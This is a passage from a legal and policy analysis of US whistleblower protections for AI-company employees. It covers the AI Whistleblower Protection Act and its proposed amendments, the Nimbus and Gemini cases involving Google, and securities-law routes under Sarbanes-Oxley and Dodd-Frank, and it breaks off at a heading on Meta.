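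The bill takes its burden of proof from the same aviation law as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so the disagreement among federal appeals courts over Trevor Murray's case against UBS would probably extend to cases against AI companies. An engineer in New York would have to show that their report actually helped cause their dismissal, while courts elsewhere might accept less.

### Security lapses

The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI "by theft or other means". The employee doesn't have to show that theft is likely, that anyone would be harmed, or that the company has ignored the problem.

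This makes it the easiest kind of report to defend. If Agreement B required the developer to put an unrestricted model on an agency's badly secured servers, an engineer could report the servers without mentioning the refusals. But a security lapse concerns who could access the model, not how it behaves. An employee who objects to the retailer's secret payments or the investor's covert influence has to show an AI violation.

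### Violations of federal law

One kind of AI violation is "any violation of Federal law" that relates to the development, deployment or use of AI. The law need not be about AI, so consumer protection law counts, which makes Agreement A a straightforward case. Anyone at either company who reasonably believed that the hidden payments deceived shoppers could tell the FTC or a member of Congress.

The bill's definition of an artificial system excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, and the developer could argue in its defence that a shopping app is one of them. The argument is weak because the bill's definition of AI also includes techniques such as machine learning, and the exception doesn't apply to them.

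An employee would have to report Agreement D as deception of customers too. If a federal agency had bought the model, the False Claims Act might be more useful, since it lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. Grassley's bill offers no reward of its own, according to Legal 500.

The violation doesn't have to be the employer's, which could help with Agreement B. For example, the agency might use the loosened model to compile files on people who attend protests. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that federal agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorised law enforcement. An engineer who reasonably believed the agency was breaking this law could report it without having to describe surveillance as a danger to public health. Section 1102.5 would probably protect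 the same report, but only if it came from an employee under Californian law, not a contractor.

The engineer would have trouble producing evidence, particularly if the contract requires zero data retention. The EU's Whistleblower Directive expressly covers breaches that are very likely to happen, whereas this part of the bill refers only to violations.

Violations of state law don't qualify. An employee who reported that Agreement B contradicted the developer's published safety framework would be reporting a breach of SB 53, which is a state law. The employee could try to argue that the framework was a deceptive statement under federal consumer law, but would then have to explain how it misled customers.

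### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The other kind of AI violation is a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues say the bill's defining feature is that it covers such dangers even when no law is broken.

Strictly, though, the bill protects reports of a bad response to a danger, not reports of the danger itself. Gitau and colleagues find no precedent for this in federal whistleblower law. They warn that an employee would have to show both that the danger exists and that the company handled it badly. A company could point to almost any response, however cosmetic, and argue that the employee had no protection. They expect courts to take years to work out what the bill means by "appropriately".

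Reports about side agreements are especially vulnerable to this defence. A developer that overlooks a flaw has no response to point to, but one that signs Agreement B will have had lawyers review it, may have limited which officials can use the model, and probably has a memo explaining why the risk is acceptable. An engineer who thinks the memo is wrong would end up arguing about how well the company weighed the risk.

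The phrase also creates a timing problem. The first person to notice a danger usually tells a supervisor before the company has had a chance to respond, so the company hasn't yet failed to respond. If it fired the person the next morning, a court might well treat the dismissal as an inappropriate response, but the employee would have to persuade the court of that, even though the law is supposed to encourage such warnings.

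The reasonable belief test reduces both problems because the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. The double burden is therefore lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest, but they are still right that Congress should delete the phrase. Employers have no good reason to punish people for complaining about dangers that the employers are already fixing, though they could defend the phrase as a way to discourage such complaints.

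A dismissal at OpenAI shows how much the bill's wording could matter. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under a plain danger standard, she would need a reasonable belief that the product posed a substantial and specific danger to children, but the bill as written would also let OpenAI argue that it had listened to her and responded appropriately.

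Even without the troublesome phrase, the danger must be to safety, health or national security. The national security ground would rarely help an employee report Agreement B, because the agency would say that the loosened model serves national security. It could help with Agreement D if the investor had ties to a foreign government and American banks or public agencies relied on the model. Damage to civil liberties or fair elections does not qualify, so an employee reporting it would need to find a breach of federal law.

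### "Any lawful act"

The bill protects a person from retaliation only for a "lawful act" in providing information. This phrase, which also appears in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, makes no difference for most reports, but it matters a great deal for Agreement C because disclosing classified terms without authorisation may be a crime. An engineer who described those terms to someone not authorised to receive them would probably have no claim.

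The bill doesn't mention classified information. It names any member of Congress as a recipient of disclosures, but it doesn't authorise AI companies' employees to give members or their staff anything classified, and it doesn't extend the separate channels for classified complaints to those employees.

The bill would still help a cleared engineer who followed the rules. The engineer could lawfully raise Agreement C with a superior cleared for the same contract, and the developer could not retaliate if the engineer reasonably believed there was an AI violation. But that superior may be the person who negotiated the contract.

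The word "lawful" could also limit protection for disclosing unclassified documents. An engineer who thinks Agreement B is lawful but dangerous might give a regulator the whole contract. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets may not cover that disclosure, because the immunity requires a suspected violation of law. The developer could then argue that the disclosure was not a lawful act.

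An ordinary NDA is less of a concern because the bill voids contractual waivers. A company could hardly make a report unlawful by having an employee promise not to make it.

### The amendments from AIWI and CARMA

Gitau and colleagues published their criticisms in July 2026 for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They want Congress to pass the bill, preferably in a stronger form. Among other amendments, they propose deleting the phrase "failure to appropriately respond."

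Another proposed change would protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law, and would add state regulators and attorneys general to the recipients of protected reports. The argument for this change is that, under the current wording, federal law would protect less than some state laws already do. With the change, an employee anywhere in the country could report that Agreement B breached SB 53, and could claim double back pay if the developer retaliated.

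The amendment on outside evaluators would cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. It would also extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation with contractual influence over that person's work, because a developer can punish an evaluator without being their employer. Grassley dealt with a similar gap in Sarbanes-Oxley, whose whistleblower section he wrote with Senator Patrick Leahy. The two senators later protested that the Department of Labor's narrow readings had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of those employees lost because they worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

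The change would protect METR's staff if they reported a developer to the government, but it would not by itself protect a developer's employee who confided in METR. Korbak and Balesni, the researchers fired by OpenAI, say they did this as part of their work.

Another amendment, modeled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, would make it illegal to impede reports. It would apply to any agreement that an employee could reasonably read as forbidding a report, whether or not the company tried to enforce it. A broad NDA attached to Agreement B could therefore be illegal even if everyone complied with it.

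The most contentious proposal would protect some disclosures to the public, including the press and the research community. An employee could go public if an earlier report had produced no adequate action within a reasonable period, if the danger to health or safety was imminent and serious, or if reporting through the usual channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. Classified information would not qualify. These conditions resemble the EU's, except that the EU sets the period for action at three or six months, whereas a US employee would have to guess what a court would consider reasonable.

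Gitau and colleagues say that letting employees go directly to the public is unprecedented in the United States. That is broadly right for private employees, but the Whistleblower Protection Act already protects some federal employees who talk to reporters, so Congress would be extending an existing idea to private companies. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a journalist about a plan to remove marshals from certain flights.

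Gitau and colleagues also propose amendments that would fine companies up to 1 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Individuals who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a substantial and specific danger. If a company dismissed a whistleblower within 90 days of their report, a court would presume retaliation unless the company proved otherwise.

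They would also count shares as part of back pay. If an engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, were out of work for a year after an unlawful dismissal, double back pay would be about $557,000 if a court counted only cash and about $1.1 million if it also counted equity.

A worker on an employer-sponsored visa who loses the job may also have to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues propose letting these workers stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending, if they make a credible showing of retaliation. They also ask for temporary court orders to keep whistleblowers in their jobs. Such orders may be less urgent than they suggest, because the bill borrows its procedures from an aviation law that already lets the Department of Labor order reinstatement before a case is over.

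None of these changes would protect an employee who reported only that a developer had broken a public promise. If Agreement B let an agency produce lawful propaganda that threatened nobody's safety, the amended bill would protect the employee no more than the original would.

### Objections from employers and senators

The bill as Grassley introduced it does not protect disclosures to the public, so AI companies' usual objection about trade secrets is a weak argument against it. The objection is stronger against the AIWI and CARMA amendments, which would let some employees publish what they know.

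Employers could more reasonably complain about the bill's breadth. It would apply to every business that uses AI and cover any federal offence connected with that use, so a dispute over a bank's loan software could become an AI whistleblower case. Protecting people who see dangers at frontier developers does not require such a wide law. But a narrower law might leave out the retailer's staff in Agreement A and anyone at a small company that adapts another developer's model.

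Rand Paul, a Republican senator, raised a more general objection to AI legislation on 16 September 2026, when he blocked a bill that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Paul said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). That argument is much weaker against Grassley's bill, which doesn't require companies to change their AI systems.

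### Attempts to pass the bill

Both versions went to committees the day they were introduced. Senator Chuck Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written in support to Bill Cassidy, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill. More than a year after the bill was introduced, Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the referral as the latest action.

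Grassley has tried to get around the committee twice. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed adding the protections to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues describe amendment 6115 as nearly identical to the original bill, S. 1792. They count its coverage of contractors as an improvement, but S. 1792 already covers independent contractors, so the difference is probably small. Placing the protections in a defence bill would not limit them to defence work.

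The amendment competed with many others. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists at least 90 amendments to the defence bill, all "ordered to lie on the table", which makes an amendment available for a vote but doesn't guarantee one. On 23 July the Senate withdrew its motion to begin considering the bill, according to BillTrack50. The final text was still unsettled at the beginning of December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add limits on selling advanced chips to China. Party leaders in the House had publicly supported chip restrictions, which gave those provisions a better chance of reaching the final bill than the whistleblower amendment had.

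In late September Grassley asked the Senate to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop. The attempt failed, and Legal 500's account does not name an objector. Senators can tell their party's leaders privately that they will object, so the public does not always learn who stopped a bill.

The failure is weak evidence of how much support the bill has. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reported that senators from both parties were blocking one another's requests in the last week before the election recess, including one to pass the Kids Online Safety Act. The Senate had also passed a separate bill in May to expand whistleblower protection for contractors' staff, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), so it is not hostile to whistleblower legislation in general.

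### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte has also pursued whistleblower protection in a much larger package. On 4 June 2026 he and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It includes section 113, "Anti-retaliation protection for AI whistleblowers", and would also create new duties for frontier developers to publish information and undergo outside audits.

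Sayidali and colleagues welcome the draft but consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. The draft defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with the same thresholds and exemption for lawful federal activity. The draft's risk-management duties would therefore have little bearing on most side agreements, especially one with a federal agency.

The package divided the two House sponsors of the whistleblower bill. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Advocacy groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, scrutinised the draft's plan to override state laws on AI development for three years.

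Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which six members introduced on 23 July. The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. It would require developers of the most capable models to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. According to BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

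Breaking these duties would be a "violation of Federal law" under Grassley's bill, so employees could report it even without the proposed amendment on state law. Section 1102.5 also covers federal statutes, so an employee who found that Agreement B contradicted the developer's risk plan might keep their best current argument under California law, even if Congress overrode SB 53's publishing rules.

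The audits would also make the gap in Grassley's bill for outside evaluators more serious. Auditors would examine developers' safeguards and might find secret exceptions to them. Yet Grassley's bill would protect an auditor only from their own employer, not from a developer that cut off their access or demanded a different auditor. Congress would need to protect auditors in the FRONTIER Act itself or adopt the amendment that Gitau and colleagues propose.

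Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported on 1 December that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Trahan's version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, which would leave more of SB 53 in place.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Grassley will lose his committee chairmanship. Until then, the defence bill gives his proposal its best chance of passing.

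## Google's work for Israel: a leaked contract and a complaint to the SEC

Until Congress passes something like Grassley's bill, an American employee who wants to expose a secret deal must rely on laws written for other purposes. In August 2025 a former Google employee used one of them, securities law, to report to the SEC that Google had helped an Israeli military contractor with AI. Two months later, journalists published the leaked terms of a much larger Israeli contract with Google and Amazon.

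### The Nimbus contract

In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI services. The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a joint investigation of the contract in October 2025. According to +972's account, which The Wire republished, the reporters obtained leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry, including a finalised version of the contract, and spoke to people familiar with the negotiations. They reported that Israel had made two unusual demands and that the companies had accepted both.

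Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* summarises findings that neither Google nor Amazon may suspend or withdraw Israel's access to its technology, even if Israel violates the terms of service. A cloud company enforces its terms mainly by cutting customers off, so this restriction would remove the main penalty for breaking them.

Microsoft, which was not part of Nimbus, had kept that power. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Israel was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone-call data from mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft investigated, and in September it cut off a defence ministry unit from some services. Globes, an Israeli business newspaper that is critical of The Guardian's coverage, says Microsoft had an ordinary commercial contract that it could easily end. Globes defends the Nimbus terms as normal for a state that is a preferred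 customer, and notes that the contract provides for arbitration of disputes and heavy penalties for a company that pulls out.

The clause makes Nimbus a side agreement because it secretly changed how a customer could use the companies' products. As in Agreement B, a government obtained an exception through a confidential contract. But the companies reportedly gave up the power to stop misuse, rather than altering a model as the developer does in Agreement B.

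The other demand applied if a foreign court ordered Google to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel. The contract reportedly required Google to reveal the country anyway, through a payment to Israel's finance ministry based on the country's telephone code. Google would pay 1,000 shekels for the United States (code 1), 3,900 for Italy (39) and 3,530 for Ireland (353). If it could not legally identify the country, it had to pay 100,000 shekels within 24 hours.

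Israel's finance ministry called the claim that its suppliers break the law false and baseless, but said the agreements were confidential and would not discuss their terms. Amazon's cloud business said it had no processes "to circumvent our confidentiality obligations on lawfully binding orders". In that statement it denied breaking secrecy orders, but did not deny signing the clause. Google also denied evading its legal obligations. Globes describes no payment by either company, so although the evidence that the clause existed is fairly good, evidence that anybody used it is missing.

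### Reporting the payment clause

Whether a payment would break American law depends on who imposed the secrecy. An agency that demands a customer's data often only asks the company to keep quiet. Common Dreams' *Jayapal and Wyden Demand Probe of 'Unlimited Surveillance' and Subpoena Abuses* reports on a letter in which two Democrats in Congress, Pramila Jayapal and Ron Wyden, argued that most such requests have no legal force and that an agency needs a time-limited court order to compel silence. Without one, Google could tell the Israeli government openly, so the code would be useful mainly when a court had forbidden disclosure.

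Outsiders would struggle to detect a violation. *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* (Rosen and Sujeeth, 2026) describes two rulings by the federal appeals court in Washington. In July 2025 the court told prosecutors they need a careful basis for secrecy orders, and in February 2026 it accepted that the records explaining those orders may stay sealed permanently. Google's legal and finance staff might be the only people who could connect a secret order with a transfer of 1,000 shekels.

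If a Google finance employee in California were told to make that transfer the day after the company complied with a sealed American order, the state's section 1102.5 would probably protect the employee for reporting the payment to a prosecutor or refusing to send it. This is because knowingly defying a court order can be criminal contempt and tipping off the subject of an investigation may be obstruction of justice, both of which are federal crimes.

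An employee who had only read the contract would have a weaker case, because Google would not yet have violated any order. The employee could argue that agreeing to violate future orders was a conspiracy. Google might reply that the contract never required anything illegal, because it let the company pay 100,000 shekels whenever the law prevented it from identifying the country. But the payment would still reveal to Israel that some foreign government had obtained its data, which a secrecy order would normally forbid too. An employee who noticed this would have a respectable argument for reasonable belief.

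The argument would not work for the Irish payment, because section 1102.5 does not cover breaches of a foreign court's order. The EU's Whistleblower Directive might not protect a colleague in Dublin either, because secrecy orders in criminal cases come mostly from national law. That colleague would have to rely on Ireland's own whistleblower act, which is broader and covers criminal offences in general.

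The employee would also need to choose the recipient carefully. Telling a newspaper about a particular order could violate the order, and neither section 1102.5 nor SB 53 protects disclosures to the press. The prosecutor who obtained the order would be the safest choice, since that person already knows about it and has good reason to care. An employee who knew of no particular order could describe the clause to any federal prosecutor without revealing anything a court had ordered kept secret.

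The clause against suspending service probably matters more to people who worry about how governments use AI, but it is harder to report because a company may lawfully agree not to cut off a customer. To be protected, an employee who knew about the clause would have had to show that it made something Google had told the public or its investors untrue. Google's staff had protested against Nimbus for years, and after some staged sit-ins, Google fired more than 50 of them in April 2024, according to a group representing the workers. None of the whistleblower laws discussed so far treats a sit-in as a protected disclosure.

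### The Gemini complaint

The former Google employee who complained to the SEC made a similar argument about different work. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) describes the confidential complaint and the internal documents that came with it.

In July 2024 Google's cloud division received a support request from an Israel Defense Forces (IDF) email address. The name on the request matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology firm that the complaint describes as an IDF contractor. The sender wanted Gemini, Google's AI model, to identify drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video more reliably, and reported a bug that sometimes made the analysis fail. Google's support staff offered suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages the sender wrote that the problem had resolved itself.

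At the time, Google's published AI principles ruled out using its AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google had adopted the principles in 2018, after staff objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and it removed both pledges in February 2025. The complaint alleges that the contractor's use contradicted these principles. It also alleges that Google broke securities law by misleading investors and regulators, because it had included its policies in federal filings.

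The former employee, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, told the Post that Google's internal ethics review was normally robust but that the company applied a double standard to Israel and Gaza. The complaint links the footage to Israel's operations in Gaza without citing specific evidence.

Google denied breaking its principles. It said its staff had given standard help-desk answers to a general question, and that the account spent "less than a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, too little for any meaningful use. The Post pointed out that Google's video intelligence service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. At that price, $200 would pay for nearly 39 hours of footage in a month, including the free allowance. The comparison is rough because the request was about Gemini, which may have cost more, but an army might still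 find 39 hours of drone video useful.

Google's other point, that answering a support ticket is not a special arrangement, is better. The documents, as the Post describes them, show no promise to the contractor. The complaint alleges that a Google employee who worked on the IDF's account was copied on the request, which would suggest that Google knew who the customer was. Even so, it seems more likely that Google failed to enforce its rules than that it secretly agreed to waive them.

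The SEC declined to comment. It does not publish complaints and is not required to investigate them, so the public may never learn what happened to this one unless the agency brings a case.

### When a broken principle misleads investors

Securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy or sell. It does not require companies to keep their promises to the public. A whistleblower who objects to weapons or surveillance work and complains to the SEC therefore has to argue that the company misled shareholders about that work.

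In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* that silence alone does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5. Keeping an agreement secret violates the rule only if the omission makes something the company has said false or misleading. Without Google's published principles on weapons, the former employee would have had very little basis for a complaint under that rule.

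Courts also tend to excuse vague statements of values. Shareholders of Hewlett-Packard sued after its chief executive violated the ethics code he had publicly championed. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against them because the code was aspirational. Google would no doubt argue that its AI principles are aspirational too. But a pledge not to pursue a particular use of AI is more specific than a general commitment to integrity, so an investor could more reasonably take it literally.

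In 2021, however, the same court allowed shareholders to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for telling investors that its risks had not materially changed, although its executives had allegedly learned of a privacy flaw in the social network Google+. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. This precedent suggests a better way to frame a report about a side agreement. Many companies warn investors that misuse of their AI *could* damage their reputation. Presenting misuse as only a possibility may be misleading if executives already know that a customer is misusing the AI with the company's permission.

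The harder problem for the Gemini complaint is materiality. A few hundred dollars a month is a trivial sum for Alphabet, and few investors would have sold their shares over one support ticket. The former employee would have to argue that the ticket mattered as a sign that Google did not apply its principles to a controversial customer. That argument might be persuasive if there were many such cases, but the documents the Post describes concern only one.

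Some investors appear to care about the wider subject. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, was backing a shareholder proposal for more oversight of Google's government AI contracts. According to a resolution on the website of PRI, a network for responsible investment, Alphabet takes on legal and reputational risks when its practices contradict its own terms of service. The resolution's examples include Nimbus and a lawsuit that Google settled in 2023 over data collection in its browser's "incognito" mode.

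Alphabet advised shareholders to vote against the proposal, saying its disclosures were already meaningful. JLens and ADL's *ADL and JLens Urge Shareholders of Alphabet Inc. to Vote AGAINST Proposal* (2026) objected that Nimbus was the only government contract the proposal named, and noted that ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise shareholders on voting, also opposed it. The disagreement does not settle what a reasonable investor would think, but an employee can more easily say they reasonably believed the Nimbus terms were material, since a very large shareholder evidently wanted to know more about such contracts.

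### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

An employee can be protected even if their report never leads to a case. Two federal statutes forbid retaliation against people who report securities violations, and their differences could decide whether a particular employee has a claim.

The older one is section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron. The text, reproduced in *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* on a federal whistleblower website, applies to companies that have publicly traded shares or must file reports with the SEC, and to subsidiaries included in their accounts. It therefore protects Google's staff through Alphabet. It covers reports of mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, violations of any SEC rule, and violations of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct is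 a violation, and can report it to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

As under Grassley's bill, employees file claims with the Department of Labor and can go to federal court if the department is slow. They have only 180 days to file. An employee who wins gets reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. No contract can waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

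The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous to whistleblowers but covers fewer people. An employee can sue without first going to the Department of Labor, generally has up to six years to sue, and can win double back pay. But the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a securities violation.

The Supreme Court applied that definition literally in 2018, in *Digital Realty v. Somers*. Paul Somers had reported suspected violations to senior managers at Digital Realty, a data-centre owner, and lost his job before he had told the SEC anything. He argued that he was still protected because Dodd-Frank also bans retaliation for disclosures protected by Sarbanes-Oxley, which include internal reports. The court ruled against him unanimously. It reasoned that Congress had wanted to encourage people to tell the SEC, and that the reference to Sarbanes-Oxley still had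 a purpose, because it protects somebody who reports to both the SEC and a manager and is punished for telling the manager.

The *Digital Realty* ruling gives employees a reason to bypass their managers. Vanatko (2018, *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections*) writes that the US Chamber of Commerce supported the narrow definition of a whistleblower because it feared many expensive lawsuits, while other commentators predicted that companies would face more investigations as people went straight to the SEC. Most successful SEC whistleblowers report internally first, presumably because they want the company to fix the problem. After the ruling, an employee who wants to report internally should write to the SEC first, even if only a day earlier, because SEC rules require the report to come before the retaliation.

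The order of reporting matters less for a Google engineer, because Sarbanes-Oxley covers internal reports. Suppose an engineer tells a manager on 1 March that a secret contract contradicts Alphabet's annual report, and Google fires the engineer that afternoon. The engineer can still bring a Sarbanes-Oxley claim until late August. If the engineer had also written to the SEC in February, they would have years to bring a Dodd-Frank claim.

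The former employee in the Gemini case reported to the SEC, so they probably met Dodd-Frank's definition of a whistleblower, provided their belief that Google had misled investors was reasonable. The contradiction between the support request and the principles was fairly clear. Google would argue that the sums were too tiny for anyone to have thought they mattered to investors. A court might well side with the employee, since the test doesn't require them to be right about materiality, but a complaint about a larger contract would be much safer.

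### How far private AI companies are covered

Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliating against whistleblowers covers private companies, which many AI developers are. The law says that "no employer" may retaliate. Private companies also sell shares and can defraud their investors, and the SEC has already enforced Rule 21F-17, its ban on impeding reports, against private firms. When OpenAI's whistleblowers complained to the SEC in 2024, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy wrote that the protections in Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley "cannot be extended to employees of private AI companies". That is largely right about Sarbanes-Oxley but wrong about Dodd-Frank. The group's warning that employees must connect their worries about AI safety to a securities violation is better supported.

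Stock market listings have changed the legal position of staff at several AI developers in 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the share sale before its listing on 19 November, and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, had raised $75 billion in June. In 2025, an Anthropic engineer who told only a manager that the company was misleading its investors would have had no claim under either act, but Sarbanes-Oxley now covers such a report.

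OpenAI's staff are still waiting for protection under section 806. In June the company filed preliminary paperwork for a listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought it would be ready in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). A confidential filing does not by itself bring a company under section 806. Until OpenAI has publicly registered shares or has to file regular reports, its employees should assume that warning a manager about investor fraud has no federal protection unless they have also told the SEC.

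There is one possible exception, because Section 806 also binds the contractors of listed companies. In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* that the section protects the contractors' own employees, so an OpenAI engineer who reported that Microsoft was deceiving its shareholders about a model OpenAI supplied might qualify. But lower courts have tended to read the ruling narrowly, and it probably wouldn't protect an engineer whose complaint was only about OpenAI.

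When a company goes public, its staff can also compare a secret deal with more of what the company has told investors. A private developer can tell a few large investors things in a closed meeting that most of its engineers will never hear about. A listed company has to publish a prospectus and annual reports, which any engineer can read. It must sometimes file important contracts too, though it can usually leave out those that are part of its ordinary business, which would include most sales to customers.

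### Confidentiality and rewards

The SEC protects a whistleblower's identity better than most other recipients of a report do. Dodd-Frank forbids the agency to release information that could reasonably be expected to identify the person, with exceptions, such as when it must give evidence to a defendant in a public case. It may share the information with prosecutors and other regulators, but American authorities that receive it must also keep it confidential. A person who wants a reward can apply anonymously through a lawyer, but must tell the SEC who they are before it pays.

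The law cannot stop a company from guessing who reported it. If only six people worked on a support ticket that turns up in an investigation, their managers can narrow the search to those six without the SEC's help. A whistleblower can reduce this risk by reporting from memory or describing several incidents, but the report may then be less convincing.

Confidentiality has another drawback for anyone who wants the public to know about a side agreement, because the SEC will not announce that it has received a complaint and may do nothing about it. The Gemini complaint became public because the Post obtained it and the former employee gave the newspaper a statement. Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Dodd-Frank lists the press as a recipient of protected disclosures, so giving a newspaper the same documents as the SEC carries a separate legal risk.

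The SEC's rewards could matter to people who stand to lose valuable shares. The agency pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects, so it would have to collect between $5.7 million and $17 million for a reward to match the $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. The whistleblower must also have provided original information that led to a successful case, so a reward is not guaranteed. The Gemini complaint seems unlikely to earn one, given how little the contractor spent.

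### Agreements A, B and D under securities law

In Agreement A, the retailer's secret payments could mislead investors if the developer had told them that its assistant was impartial or that it earned nothing from recommendations. The deception could be material even if the payments were small, because trust in the assistant's advice may be most of what the developer sells. Hardly any single customer's payments would matter for their size alone to a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it began trading (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026).

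An employee of a listed developer may not need to mention investors. Section 806 covers reports of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money by deception. Taking money to steer shoppers with false advice could qualify. The statute doesn't require the victims of wire fraud to be shareholders, although some courts have read it to require this. If the retailer is listed, its staff have the same protection. Employees of a private developer have to take the narrower route of telling the SEC how the payments deceived investors.

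A complaint about Agreement B would resemble the Gemini complaint, and it would depend just as heavily on what the developer has published. If the developer has told investors that no government can obtain a version of its model with weaker refusals, the contract makes that statement false, and an employee can report it to the SEC whether or not anyone misuses the model. This partly fills the gap in California's law, because the harm can be to civil liberties and need not involve 50 casualties. But if the developer's usage policy reserves the right to make exceptions for governments, or doesn't mention them, there may be no misleading statement to report. Google deleted its pledges on weapons and surveillance more than a year before it signed its 2026 contract with the Pentagon, so an employee could not use those pledges against that contract.

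It would be hard to call a deal material if it only gave a small agency a model with loosened restrictions. It would not be hard if the contract brought in a tenth of the developer's revenue, particularly if other customers would leave when they heard about it. An employee who reports Agreement B should therefore identify the statement to investors that it contradicts and explain what the company could lose if the contract became public. Engineers do not normally analyze contracts this way, and many would need a lawyer to write the report.

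Securities law suits Agreement D best because the other shareholders are among its victims. They own part of a company whose product secretly serves one investor, and they would want to know that before buying or selling shares. The agreement also contradicts the developer's published rules, which makes those public statements false. If the company is listed and the investor holds more than 5 per cent of its voting shares, SEC rules generally require the company to disclose any transaction with that investor worth more than $120,000 in which the investor has a material interest. An employee could report a failure to disclose as a violation in itself, without having to prove that anybody was deceived.

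The company might reply that no transaction took place, since the investor paid and signed nothing. It would also be hard to show that a private conversation with the chief executive was worth $120,000. The employee could still argue that the company had misled investors about whose interests its model served. Dodd-Frank would protect that report at a private developer too, as long as the employee went to the SEC before the company identified and fired them.

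## Meta's dealings with China and the order against a former executive

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy executive at Facebook, also went to the SEC. She alleged that the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had secretly offered China censorship tools and access to user data in the hope of entering its market. She then published a book under her own name, and Meta used a contract she had signed in 2017 to stop her from promoting it.

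### The allegations and Meta's answer

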